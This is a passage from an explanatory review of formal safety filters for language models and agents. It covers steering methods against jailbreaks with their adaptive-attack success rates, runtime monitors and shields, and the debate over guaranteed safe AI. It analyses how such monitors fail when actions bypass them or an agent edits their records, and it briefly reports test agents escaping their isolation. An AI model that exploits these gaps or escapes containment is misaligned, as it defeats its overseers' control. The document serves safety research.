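By their theorem, if the assumed dynamics hold near the current activations, the correction keeps h from becoming negative and shrinks any existing violation by at least the factor e^(−α) per token. A violation would halve within about 7 tokens at α = 0.1 and within about 69 at α = 0.01. The guarantee that h never becomes negative applies to a stricter filter than the one they ran, because their algorithm corrects the activations only after they have left the safe set.

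### Results on four models

Tran and colleagues tested BarrierSteer on 80 harmful behaviours held out of training. The standard test averages results across nine attack methods that also appeared in the training data. An adaptive attack, which the attacker tunes against the defended model, appeared only in the test. The table gives the share of successful attacks without and with BarrierSteer.

| Model | Standard attacks | Adaptive attack |
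|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% → 0.0% | 70% → 53% |
| Ministral-8B | 51.2% → 0.8% | 74% → 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% → 1.3% | 72% → 1.6% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% → 0.7% | 62% → 25% |

The method stopped nearly all standard attacks, but its protection against the adaptive attack varied greatly. The Gemma result is an average over runs with a standard deviation of 23 percentage points. SaP did worse in the same tests, where 5% to 24% of standard attacks and 63% to 76% of adaptive attacks succeeded.

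Tran and colleagues state that they used α = 0.01 for these results, but the figures for Gemma, Ministral and Llama match those they report elsewhere for α = 0.1. At α = 0.01, the adaptive attack succeeded 73% of the time on Gemma, 61% on Ministral and 19% on Llama. The rate for Gemma is slightly higher than without any defence. Standard attacks on Ministral succeeded 8.6% of the time at that setting.

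On Gemma, Tran and colleagues also tested the same learned barrier as a detector only, using it to decide when to apply a fixed correction. Standard attacks then succeeded 12.5% or 18.2% of the time, depending on the correction, compared with 0% for BarrierSteer. The barrier's gradient therefore adds protection beyond what detection provides.

They also trained 14 barriers for different categories of harm and merged them with a soft minimum. On Qwen2-1.5B, the merged barrier reduced harmful responses from 22.8% to 0.9%, while single barriers averaged 4.7%. This result depends on the constant ρ, which sets how closely the soft minimum follows the true minimum. At their choice of ρ = 0.01, the soft minimum of 14 equal values is (ln 14)/0.01, or about 264, below them. The merged barrier can therefore produce a huge correction when one barrier is only slightly negative. At ρ = 50, the gap is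 at most about 0.05, and 7.6% of responses were harmful, more than the single-barrier average. They report no measure of usefulness, so whether the stronger correction made responses less useful is unknown.

### Over-refusal and lost ability

A model that refuses everything is safe but useless, so Tran and colleagues also measured over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model turns down. At the settings in the table above, BarrierSteer raised over-refusal by at most 4 percentage points. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by less than 2 points.

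Stronger steering on Qwen2-1.5B was much more costly.

| α | Adaptive attack succeeds | Over-refusal | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 56% |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 56% |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50% |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 38% |

At the strongest setting, the filter made the model refuse about three in four harmless requests and lose much of its general knowledge. Stronger steering did not protect Gemma from the adaptive attack, which still succeeded 67% of the time at α = 1, even though the model's MMLU score had fallen from 72% to 65%.

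Tran and colleagues claim that BarrierSteer preserves the models' usefulness. This is roughly true of three models at the published settings, but Qwen2-1.5B's score on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, fell from 25% to 13%. Reducing the steering strength (α = 0.001) did not raise the score. SaP and two methods that apply fixed corrections also lowered it to 12–13%. These similar scores suggest a common cause in how the researchers applied or tested the methods. The paper does not explain the drop, so the claim is not yet supported for this model.

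Other defences have the same trade-off. Adding a reminder about responsible behaviour to the prompt reduced the adaptive attack's success rate on Llama2-7B to 2%, almost as low as with BarrierSteer, but it also raised over-refusal from 42% to 68% and cut the mathematics score by more than half.

### Predicting where the text is heading

BRT-Align tries to act before the offensive words appear. Let l(x) be 0.5 minus the probability, according to a classifier, that the text so far is offensive. The forbidden set is l ≤ 0. The value V(x) is the lowest l that the text will reach if the model continues without interference:

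V(xₜ) = min{ l(xₜ), V(xₜ₊₁) }.

This is the discrete Hamilton–Jacobi equation without the choice of control. The states with V ≤ 0 form the backward reachable tube, from which the unsteered model will produce offensive text. The set V > 0 is therefore, in principle, forward invariant for the unsteered model. It is not the viability kernel, because steering may still prevent offensive text from a state outside the set.

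Karnik and Bansal trained one network with a discounted form of this equation and a simpler one that labels every token by the finished text's score. On Llama2-7B, the network trained with the equation flagged 98% of unsafe completions and passed 75% of safe ones. The simpler network flagged 96% and passed 84%.

These figures still imply many false alarms, because most completions are safe. About 14% of Llama2-7B's completions on the main test set were offensive, or about 141 in every 1,000. The network trained with the equation would flag 139 of those 141 and 215 of the 859 safe ones, so about six in ten alarms would be false.

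In the same comparison, SaP flagged almost everything as unsafe. Chen and colleagues had reported 84% to 91% accuracy for SaP on their own data, so its performance evidently depends on the data and the definition of harm.

Karnik and Bansal say that BRT-Align anticipates harmful completions 7 to 10 tokens in advance on average. However, their table gives the position of the first flagged token, which averages between 7 and 12 for the five models they tested. It doesn't give the warning time, which is the distance from that token to the first offensive word. They do show individual cases where the alarm came several words before an insult.

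When V falls to a threshold, the filter tries random vectors up to a maximum length and adds the one that gives the highest V. It therefore picks the safest vector it finds within the limit instead of the smallest sufficient one, although the abstract calls the change minimal. For Qwen2-1.5B the limit was 100, while the longest activation vector at that layer had a length of 80.

On prompts that otherwise led to offensive text, the version trained with the equation made 54% (Falcon-7B) to 85% (Qwen2-1.5B) of responses inoffensive, compared with 12% to 40% for SaP. The gain over all prompts was smaller because most responses were already inoffensive. For Qwen2-1.5B, the inoffensive share rose from 92% to 97%.

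The same classifier defined the forbidden set and scored the results, so any response it classified as safe counted as a success. In one published example, the steered model replaces a violent passage with a question about how it would feel to be in the shoes of a snowstorm. Karnik and Bansal acknowledge that steering made some responses less coherent, that they tested only for offensive language, and that real use would require tests against adaptive attackers.

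### What the guarantee covers

Tran and colleagues describe BarrierSteer's guarantees as conditional on the learned barriers capturing the intended safety property. The guarantees also depend on other conditions, including the choice of state. One layer's activations for one token are not a complete state, because what the model writes next also depends on its cache. Two texts could therefore have the same activations at layer 20 and continue differently. The cache stores two vectors per layer for every token so far, which comes to 64,000 vectors after 1,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers. Karnik and Bansal call the cache the exact state, but leave it out because it keeps growing.

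The assumed dynamics x′ = u are also much simpler than the model's. These models use the standard transformer design, in which a token's activations at layer 20 depend on the token itself and on what the first 20 layers computed for earlier tokens. A correction made after layer 20 affects only the later layers, and through them the choice of the next token. If the correction doesn't change that choice, the next token's activations at layer 20 are the same as they would have been without it. Tran and colleagues reply that they use the assumption only to choose a direction for one small step, and that they check the barrier again at every token.

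This assumption makes the barrier condition almost trivial to satisfy. If the control can change the activations in any direction and by any amount, every h with a nonzero gradient is a control barrier function. In the car example, this would mean that the driver could set the distance and the speed at will. The distance alone would then be a valid barrier function, without any need to work out stopping distances. The fact that BarrierSteer's networks satisfy the condition therefore provides no information about how the language model behaves.

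Even under these dynamics, a correction of finite size may not have the effect the gradient predicts, because the boundary is curved. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that one correction may not bring the activations into the safe set. LiSeCo avoids this problem because its boundary is flat.

The safe set is based on a classifier's labels. Tran and colleagues used the same classifier to label the training responses and to score the final ones, so its mistakes affect both the filter and the test. They accept that finite data cannot cover every possible response, and propose adding barriers as people discover new kinds of harm.

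Safe activations do not ensure safe text. Tran and colleagues acknowledge that later layers can still produce a harmful response from activations that the barrier classifies as safe. Cheng and Amo Alonso give conditions under which controlling the activations also controls the text, but they describe the assumptions they need as rigid and call control of model behaviour an open problem. These filters also do not check what happens outside the text, such as which files a software agent deletes.

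Tran and colleagues say that BarrierSteer provides no worst-case guarantee for text. They argue that it is still useful because classifiers that read activations already detect harmful output well enough for commercial systems. This reasonably justifies using the method as one layer of protection, and the results on standard attacks support that use. But the adaptive attack succeeded 53% of the time on Gemma, the largest of the four models, so the method is far from keeping a system out of a forbidden set.

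## Keeping software agents out of forbidden outcomes

A software agent built on a language model can mislead or offend people with text, and it can also spend money, delete files and send messages. It takes these actions through tool calls, which are requests that ordinary software carries out for the model. A program placed between the model and its tools can inspect each request before it is carried out. The program can calculate a request's effect exactly (for example, a payment of 20 lowers a balance by 20), whereas a filter on activations has to estimate what they represent.

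### What a monitor can enforce

In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider (2000) worked out which rules a monitor can enforce by watching another program run and halting it just before a step that would break a rule. The monitor can base this decision on what the program has done so far and what it is about to do, but not on what it might do later or might have done instead.

The monitor must therefore judge each run without comparing it with other runs. It also cannot wait to see whether a later step repairs a violation, because the program might stop first. Schneider concludes that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties, whose violations happen at a definite point and cannot be undone.

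For example, a monitor can enforce a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor only needs to store whether the program has read a file. Adding that fact to the state turns a rule about the past into an ordinary forbidden set.

A monitor that observes a single run of a program cannot determine whether a reply leaks a password, because that depends on whether a different password would have produced a different reply. The monitor can enforce only a stricter rule, such as blocking all replies after the program reads the password.

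A rule that nobody waits more than ten seconds for a resource is a safety property, but Schneider shows that the monitor can't enforce it, because halting the program doesn't stop the clock. The monitor can enforce a limit of ten program steps, since a halted program takes no more steps. In control terms, halting is the monitor's only control input, so the monitor can keep the system only in sets that halting makes invariant.

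### A spending floor

Suppose an agent manages an account with a balance of 50 and no income, and the balance must never fall below zero. The agent takes out two subscriptions that cost 10 a month each and cannot be cancelled. A monitor that checks only whether the account can cover today's payment approves both. The first month's charges leave 30, and the second month's leave 10. The third month's charges take the balance to −10.

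The monitor could have prevented this only when the agent signed the contracts. After that, the state was still permitted, but no action could avoid the forbidden outcome, just as the car 30 m from the wall at 20 m/s could not stop in time.

The remedy is to count commitments. Let b be the balance and c the total of all payments that the agent has promised but not yet made, and define

h = b − c.

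The commitments c correspond to the car's stopping distance. Signing a contract worth p in total raises c by p, so h falls by p. Paying an instalment lowers b and c by the same amount, so h does not change. If the gate approves a contract or purchase only when p is at most h, then h never falls below zero. The balance b equals h + c, and c is never negative, so the balance never falls below zero either.

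If each subscription lasted three months, the first would commit 30 and leave h at 20, so the gate would refuse the second. If the subscriptions never end, c is infinite and the gate must refuse even one. If 15 reliably arrives each month before the charges, the account can support one subscription forever. Two would reduce the balance by 5 a month and take it below the floor in the eleventh month, so a monitor that checked only the next six months would approve both.

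The proof requires every payment and contract to pass through the gate, a requirement Schneider calls complete mediation. A bank fee of 5 that bypasses the gate lowers h without any check, and so does a purchase by a second agent with access to the account. Schneider also requires isolation, meaning the program cannot alter the monitor or its records. Without isolation, an agent could edit the list of commitments and make c arbitrarily small.

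### Shields that plan ahead

The total money committed is the sum of the individual commitments, so the formula for h is easy to find. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues showed how a computer can find the safe actions for more complicated rules. They designed their method for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximize a reward and may try dangerous actions while learning.

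To build a shield, the computer needs a safety rule, written in a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next", and a simplified model of the environment with finitely many states. It treats the environment as an opponent and finds the viability kernel, which is the set of states from which the agent can keep following the rule whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every possible response from the environment leads to another state in the kernel. The shield can either give the learner a list of safe actions or replace an unsafe action the learner has chosen.

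One example is a water tank that must neither run dry nor reach 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, users draw up to 1 litre a second, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. Opening the valve may therefore add 6 litres before the agent can close it again, so the shield forbids opening it when the level is above 93 litres.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that a shielded agent never breaks the rule. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if some environment consistent with the model could then cause a violation. Both proofs depend on the model. If the pipe delivers 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres can overfill the tank. The shield also has to stay in place after training, because the learner may still choose unsafe actions that the shield has always replaced.

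*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically for small grid worlds, including one where an adversary tries to catch the agent. This is possible because a grid world is a program with known rules, but nobody has a complete set of rules for how an online shop, its customers and their banks will respond to an agent.

### Failure defined by outcomes

Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025), in *From Refusal to Recovery*, replace the written model with learning in a simulator. They define failure by what happens in the world, such as a crash or an overspent budget, instead of by the text an agent writes. Let l(s) be the distance of the world's state s from failure. In the shopping test, l is the budget minus the total in the cart.

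The agent never observes s directly. It has only a latent state z, an internal summary of its recent observations and actions. The latent safe set is a viability kernel defined on z instead of s. As in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a value function describes it:

V(z) = max over actions of min{ l(next s), expected V(next z) }.

The quantity being maximized, Q(z, a), is the value of taking action a now. If Q is positive for the agent's proposed action, the guardrail allows that action. Otherwise, it substitutes the action with the highest Q. Training therefore produces both a monitor and a fallback policy, whereas most guardrails for language models can only refuse. Pandya and colleagues built their guardrail, ReGuard, by fine-tuning a language model with about a billion parameters.

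In the driving test, the model cannot refuse to act. A simulated car moves at a constant 10 m/s past two round obstacles, and the model reads a description of the scene and chooses to steer left, right or straight on. The table shows the results when each policy steered for the whole drive.

| Policy | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with full access to the car's state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
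| ReGuard, from text alone | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on another model's judgement of each action | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the policy with full access, so the text contained most of the information needed. The untrained models date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may steer much better.

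Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to correct three other language models only when its monitor predicted failure, which raised their success rates without retraining for each model. An alternative monitor, trained to recognize only actions that cause a crash at the next step, did not help much even when paired with a good fallback policy, because it predicted failure too late for any steering to work. The braking car's one-step check has the same fault.

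In the shopping test, the agent had to bring a cart under $50 by removing at most five items. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, as did GPT-4o without any guardrail. ReGuard's base model succeeded with five. Eight carts are too few to tell these results apart, since seven successes are compatible with a true success rate from about 47% to nearly 100%. Removing the five most expensive items gives the lowest total the agent can reach, so a short sorting program would succeed whenever success is possible.

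The last test used a language model to simulate a human driver, whom ReGuard could influence only through written advice. Failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%, with ReGuard giving advice at 62% of the steps. When the simulated driver listened only to advice that seemed urgent, failures fell only from 67.8% to 57.1%. In both cases ReGuard had already received the steering direction from the policy with full state access. The test therefore measured how well ReGuard could persuade the driver, not whether it could work out the safe action.

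### Why an expected value gives no worst-case guarantee

The value function averages over what might happen next. Suppose a purchase keeps the account within its limit today. In nine cases out of ten, the account's lowest future margin is 60, but in the tenth, a hidden charge takes it to −40. The expected value is 0.9·60 − 0.1·40 = 50, so the guardrail approves the purchase, even though one such purchase in ten puts the account over its limit. A worst-case version would use −40 and reject the purchase.

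The latent state z causes a similar problem. Two accounts may look identical to the agent even though one has a pending charge. Pandya and colleagues note that a robust version would require every world state consistent with z to be safe, but for simplicity they assume that z corresponds to a single world state.

Training also discounts the future by a factor of 0.99 per step. If the margin is 1 until an inevitable failure and −1 from then on, the discounted value is positive whenever the failure is at least 69 steps away. This makes little difference on a 90-metre track that the car covers in about 18 steps. But an agent that makes one decision a day could sign a contract certain to ruin the account in three months and still get a positive value.

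The learned network adds errors, and nobody has bounded them. In the driving test, ReGuard's monitor passed 99% of the actions from which its fallback policy could keep the car safe, but caught only 56% of those from which the fallback failed. The monitor overestimated the fallback's ability to recover, which is the dangerous kind of error for a safety filter. Training also needs a simulator that reports outcomes reliably, and Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that many agent tasks lack one.

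### Rules for tool calls

Many developers write rules instead of learning a value function. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) gives each rule a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the agent is about to transfer money and the recipient is not a verified family member, the software asks the user to confirm. Other responses stop the agent, run a prepared action or make the model reconsider.

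These rules work like Schneider's monitor, and the language doesn't guarantee that a safe action will still exist at the next step. A rule that compares each payment with the balance would allow both subscriptions. The user can write a rule that counts commitments, but only if they anticipate the need for it.

In tests with a simulated household robot, the rules cut the share of hazardous tasks the agent carried out from up to 79%, depending on the category, to zero. Its success rate on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from the benchmark's descriptions of the risks, so the result shows that the rules can express known hazards but doesn't test whether they cover unforeseen ones. In the tests on computer code, the rules flagged 333 programs, 58 of which the researchers judged harmless on inspection.

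Rules written by a language model caught 87% of risky programs and prevented violations in five of eight driving scenarios. For the household robot, the abstract gives a precision of 95.56% and a recall of 70.96%, which would mean the rules missed about 29% of hazards, but the results section gives 95.56% as the share of hazards caught.

In *ShieldAgent*, Chen, Kang and Li (2025) use a language model to turn policy documents into logical rules, and training gives each rule a weight. The software then compares how well the situation fits the weighted rules with and without the proposed action, and allows the action if the difference is at least a chosen threshold. Chen and colleagues say control barrier certificates inspired this condition. But the condition doesn't keep a safe set invariant, and an action that breaks one rule can pass if it satisfies enough others. The researchers chose weights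 because some extracted rules are wrong, and enforcing all of them strictly would block too many harmless actions.

On its own benchmark, ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the broken rules and wrongly flagged 4.8% of safe runs. When it supervised a live web agent, 50.7% of the tasks the agent completed on GitLab, a code-sharing site, complied with the policies, up from 22.8% without supervision. The highest compliance rate on any site was 80.5%, on a map site. Recognizing violations in recorded runs is therefore easier than getting an agent to finish its work without them.

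Several systems from 2026 address rules that span many steps. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) observes that most defences in use check one call at a time, and tests a general-purpose monitor for temporal logic on recorded runs. The monitor's logic can refer to particular data, such as the amount of an earlier payment, which a rule about commitments needs. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) points out that rules without temporal operators can require an earlier event, such as approval before a payment, but not a follow-up action, such as sending a receipt. Its contracts separate what the agent guarantees from what it assumes about its environment.

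*Soteria* (2026) comes closest to a safety filter with a backup plan. It verifies a plan before the agent starts, blocks tool calls that break the specification, and uses the verified plan to give the agent a way to continue. The verification assumes that each tool follows a contract, for example that a payment with a valid amount and method returns a confirmation number. If a real payment service charges twice, the proof no longer describes what happened. Software also translates the policies from ordinary language into logic, so if a wrong translation passes validation, the system would enforce the wrong rule.

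### Where exact invariants hold

Some invariants in software are exact because the program's records are the state. Schneider gives access control as an example. The state lists the users, the objects such as files, and each user's rights to each object. A user can perform an operation only with the necessary right, and only someone with a control right over an object can grant or remove rights to it. Refusing a request leaves the state unchanged, so a safe action is always available. The proof doesn't have to account for physical wear or disturbances such as wind, and it covers every sequence of requests, whether they come from a person, a program or an adversarial language model.

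A ledger of account balances works the same way. If every transfer subtracts from one account exactly what it adds to another, the total never changes. If the software also rejects any transfer larger than the sender's balance, no account falls below zero. The check and the update must form one indivisible step. Otherwise two requests for 30 could each read a balance of 50, pass the check and together take the account to −10.

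These guarantees hold only if the software works as designed and every operation goes through it. Schneider warns that a program may have many ways to send a message, some obscure, and that a rule about sending must cover them all. The guarantees also cover only the records, so an agent with the right to delete a file can still delete the wrong one.

The same gap appears if the two subscriptions each charge 10 a month to a prepaid card that starts with 50 and rejects any payment it cannot cover. In the third month, the card pays one charge and declines the other. Its balance stops at zero, which satisfies the invariant, but the user still owes 10.

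## Whether invariance can be guaranteed in open software and social systems

The prepaid card kept its balance at or above zero because one company's software recorded every payment and could refuse any of them. A software agent that emails strangers and orders from other firms' shops is part of a system that nobody fully records or controls. So are a bank's depositors and a chatbot's users. To apply a barrier function to such a system, we need five premises:

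1. Someone can measure the state, or at least bound the error in measuring it.
2. Someone can bound how the state will change under each action.
3. Someone can define the forbidden set in terms of that state.
4. From every state in the safe set, some available action keeps the system there.
5. Every action that affects the state passes through the filter, unless the bounds on the dynamics already allow for it.

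The proof of invariance applies to a bank or a country just as it does to a car, provided all five conditions hold. A system that doesn't meet one of them may still be safe, but the proof is no longer a reason to think so.

### Measuring the state and defining harm

*Human-AI Safety* (Bajcsy and Fisac, 2024) treats a person and an AI system as a single dynamical system. Its state includes the outside world, the person's beliefs and intentions, and the AI system's internal representation of the interaction. The AI system has direct access only to its own representation. The forbidden set contains the states that violate one of the person's critical needs, such as those in which the person is injured or financially ruined.

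A driver-assistance system can detect a crash, but a chatbot may never learn how its racist remark affected the reader. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore have the filter avoid a substitute set of internal states, those in which the AI system judges that harm may have occurred. A guarantee about this set can still hold when a person is harmed, if the AI system fails to recognize the harm.

In one of Bajcsy and Fisac's examples, a child asks a chatbot how to make popcorn. If the chatbot only says to put the kernels in a bowl, the child may put a metal bowl in the microwave. Nobody could list every such hazard in advance, so Bajcsy and Fisac hope to draw on the common sense that language models learn in training. When they gave GPT-4 a transcript of such a conversation, its output included a warning that the bowl might not be microwave-safe. They call this evidence anecdotal. Some needs, such as avoiding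 an allergen, also differ between people, and the system would have to learn these from each person.

For a whole society, the forbidden set is even harder to define. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone posts it with the wrong date, so examining the photograph alone cannot show whether it will misinform anyone. The state would have to include what the audience believes. People also disagree about which outcomes to forbid, as they do about climate thresholds.

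### A reserve whose depositors react

Suppose a bank must keep its reserve h at or above zero and can raise at most 2 a day. Depositors withdraw 1 a day when the reserve is 10, and more as it falls, because they fear that the bank will run out:

withdrawals = 1 + 3(1 − h/10), for h between 0 and 10.

If the bank raises as much as it can, then

h′ = 2 − 1 − 3(1 − h/10) = 0.3h − 2.

This is negative whenever h is below 6.67, so the lowest reserve the bank can maintain is about 6.7. A reserve of 7 can climb back to 10 in just under eight days, but a reserve of 6 falls to zero in the same time, whatever the bank does.

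If withdrawals had stayed at 1, the bank could have added 1 a day even with an empty reserve, and the lowest level it could hold would have been zero. An analyst who had seen the bank only with a full reserve would have measured withdrawals of 1 and wrongly put the edge of the safe set at zero.

A stronger reaction raises the smallest level the bank can hold. If we replace the 3 with k, this level is 10(1 − 1/k) for any k above 1, so it is 5 for k = 2 and 8.3 for k = 6. If k is 1 or less, the reaction is harmless.

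To get a useful answer, the bank has to know how withdrawals depend on the reserve. If it instead treated withdrawals as a bounded disturbance of between 1 and 4 a day, the viability kernel would be empty, because the bank cannot raise 4 a day.

The bank's rule can change that relationship. Suppose the bank announces that it will stop paying out when the reserve falls to a level b. Depositors now worry about the reserve reaching b instead of zero, and withdraw 1 + 3(1 − (h − b)/10). The smallest level the bank can hold without stopping payments is then b + 6.7. If it sets b at 6.7 to be safe, that level becomes 13.3, and raising b again raises it further. Stopping payments protects the reserve, but then depositors cannot get their money.

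Depositors' reactions can also help the bank. Douglas Diamond and Philip Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, analysed a bank that knows how many depositors really need their money early. If the bank promises to stop payments after that many withdrawals, the other depositors have no reason to run, because they know enough will be left for them. So whether an announced limit calms or alarms depositors depends on their beliefs, and the bank may not be able to infer those from past withdrawals.

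### Trading halts

Stock exchanges also announce levels at which they will stop trading. In January 2016 China introduced a circuit breaker that paused its stock markets for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of large companies, moved by 5% from the previous day's close, and closed them for the day if it moved by 7%. On 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, prices fell through both levels. On 7 January they did so again within half an hour of the markets opening, and the regulator suspended the rule from the next day.

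The regulator said the circuit breaker was not the main cause of the falls but had produced a "magnet effect". Traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being locked in, which pushes the price towards the threshold. The episode alone cannot prove that the effect occurred, because investors were also reacting to weak economic news and a falling currency.

Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, found that in a mathematical model of trading, a halt rule makes prices more volatile and so raises the chance of reaching the threshold that triggers a halt. Evidence from real markets is mixed. David Cho, Jeffrey Russell and colleagues (2003), in *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits*, found that prices on the Taiwan Stock Exchange accelerated towards their upper daily limit, but found only weak evidence of acceleration towards the lower limit,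 which is the one that matters in a crash.

David Abad and Roberto Pascual (2007) found no magnet effect in Spain, where a stock that reaches its price limit goes into a short auction. *On the Magnet Effect of Price Limits* reports that prices close to a limit reached it less often than expected, and that the most aggressive traders became more patient as prices neared it. In March 2020, US share prices fell to the 7% threshold on four days but never reached the next one, at 13%.

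The design of the rule may explain some of these differences. Traders have less to fear from a short auction than from a market that closes for the day, and China's two thresholds were only two percentage points apart. But a designer cannot assume that traders will ignore a new threshold just because prices were stable without one.

The economist Robert Lucas pointed out in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that patterns in past economic data depend partly on what people expect the government to do, so a change of policy can alter those patterns. This is known as the Lucas critique. In control terms, the dynamics depend on the controller, so data that predate a filter may not provide the bounds it needs.

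Bounds that do not depend on behaviour avoid this problem. For example, depositors can never withdraw more than they have deposited, so a bank that kept every deposit in reserve could always pay them, though it would have nothing to lend.

### A game against the user's worst response

Bajcsy and Fisac include people's reactions by treating the interaction as a game. The AI system chooses an action, and an imagined adversary then chooses the worst response that the person might make. With z for the AI system's internal state and l(z) for its margin from failure, the value function is

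V(z) = max over actions of min over responses of min{ l(z), expected V(next z) }.

This is the discrete Hamilton–Jacobi equation with the person's response as the disturbance. It takes the worst case over responses but averages over what the AI system will observe next, so a positive value gives no worst-case guarantee. The same is true of the outcome-based guardrail ReGuard.

The theorem requires a monitor that correctly predicts whether a fallback policy would keep the interaction out of the failure set. It also requires the person's responses to stay within an assumed set. Under these conditions, if the fallback is safe at the start, the filter keeps the interaction out of the failure set whatever the AI system's ordinary policy proposes.

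This set largely determines how useful the filter is. If it includes everything a person could physically do, almost no advice counts as safe, because someone could misuse even a recipe. If it leaves out reckless behaviour, such as knowingly doing something harmful, the chatbot can be helpful, but the guarantee no longer covers reckless users.

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest using language models to simulate a range of human responses. This may reveal dangerous responses the designer had missed, but it cannot show that none remain. The Lucas critique applies here too, since users may change their behaviour once they learn what the filter allows. Bajcsy and Fisac acknowledge that guarantees under general models of human behaviour are still an open problem.

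### Too little control, and actions that bypass the filter

Even with a good model, the filter may not have enough control. Once an agent publishes a private file, other people can copy it and the agent cannot make it private again, so the filter has to act before publication. Refusing an action can also be unsafe, because an agent that manages a hospital's drug orders can cause harm by failing to place one. In societies, control is usually divided among many people, and the fishery's kernel became empty when outsiders could take even a modest extra catch.

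The filter must also monitor every relevant action, which is difficult even on one company's computers. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI reached outside systems that their isolation was meant to block, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* and an independent investigation by the research organization METR, both published that August. A proof that assumes isolation does not cover such a case, so the isolation needs its own test or proof.

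### The debate over guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want proofs of safety for the most capable AI systems despite these difficulties. In *Provably Safe Systems*, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro (2023) argue that no system, however intelligent, can do what is provably impossible. They propose hardware that runs a program only if it comes with a proof that it meets a safety specification. An untrusted AI system could write both the program and the proof, because checking a proof is much easier than finding one, and a small trusted program can do the checking.

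*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model. These correspond to the dynamics, the permitted set and a method for finding certificates, so the approaches depend on much the same premises as a barrier function.

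Critics object that a proof applies only to the model. One proposed application is a DNA synthesis machine that makes a sequence only if its risk of harm is proven to be acceptably low. That risk depends on what the sequence could do inside human bodies. In 2022 researchers at the University of Illinois simulated a bacterium with a minimal genome for 20 minutes of its life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a virus can affect it for years. Even with a perfect model, someone would have to measure the body's initial state. A buyer would also have to check that the actual machine matches the one in the proof.

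Defenders reply that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. This is a good answer for software and hardware, but nobody can redesign the human body or the public to make them easier to model.

In another reply, Martinez Suñe points out that the specification can limit the probability of harm, so the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. This makes the goal more realistic, but the verifier still calculates the probability from the world model. Suppose a proof puts the chance of disaster at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the model leaves out something important, in which case the chance of disaster is 10%. The overall chance is then about one in a thousand, and reducing it much would require a better model, since a better proof would barely change it.

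The hardest case is an AI system that can manipulate people. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the position paper's co-authors, presents the approach as suited to systems that may be unsafe to interact with directly because they could exploit human psychology. A commenter on the reply asks how anyone could produce a sound over-approximation of human psychology, meaning a set of possible reactions guaranteed to include the real ones. Bajcsy and Fisac have to assume the same set, and nobody appears to know how to construct one that is both reliable and narrow enough to be useful.

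In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark says that artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds should be illegal, just as it is illegal to sell a drug without them. But the safety evidence for drugs comes mainly from trials, not from proofs about a model of the body. The comparison supports requiring strong evidence of safety, but not necessarily a mathematical proof. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) says he likes formal verification and favours a portfolio of approaches, but thinks that many papers substantially over-claim.

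### What happened to the gatekeeper plan

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is putting £59 million into a programme based on these ideas. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the updated thesis of May 2026, explains that the programme originally aimed to show that advanced AI could be economically useful under mathematical guarantees, and to build a consensus that powerful AI should be deployed only through verifiable "gatekeepers". Such a consensus would have helped to ensure that every relevant action passed through a filter.

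Ammann, who now directs the programme, writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, rapid progress disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. Anyone who can run such a model on their own computers can run it without the gatekeeper.

ARIA also cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialized machine learning for the programme. In an interview, ARIA (2025) says it did so because it expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. The agency moved the money into tools that help AI agents write and check proofs, dropped a planned round of funding for physical applications, and made cybersecurity its first priority.

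By late 2026 ARIA was backing eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million. Their targets include code that runs on millions of Android devices and software for containing AI agents. In a further call, ARIA asks for machine-checked proofs "under clearly stated threat models and assumptions", and a separate team will attack each verified system. According to Ammann, seL4, an earlier verified operating-system kernel, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a helicopter with people aboard, in a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. But the work needed for such proofs has grown steeply with the size of the system, and the new projects will test whether AI can change that.

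The programme has moved towards systems in which the five premises are easier to satisfy. ARIA attributed the move to the speed of AI progress and the poor prospects for gatekeepers, so it is not evidence that proofs about physical systems failed. Some theoretical work still concerns uncertain environments. ARIA's *Funded projects* page lists research on supermartingale certificates, which extend the method used earlier to bound the probability of leaving a safe set.

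### Narrower guarantees

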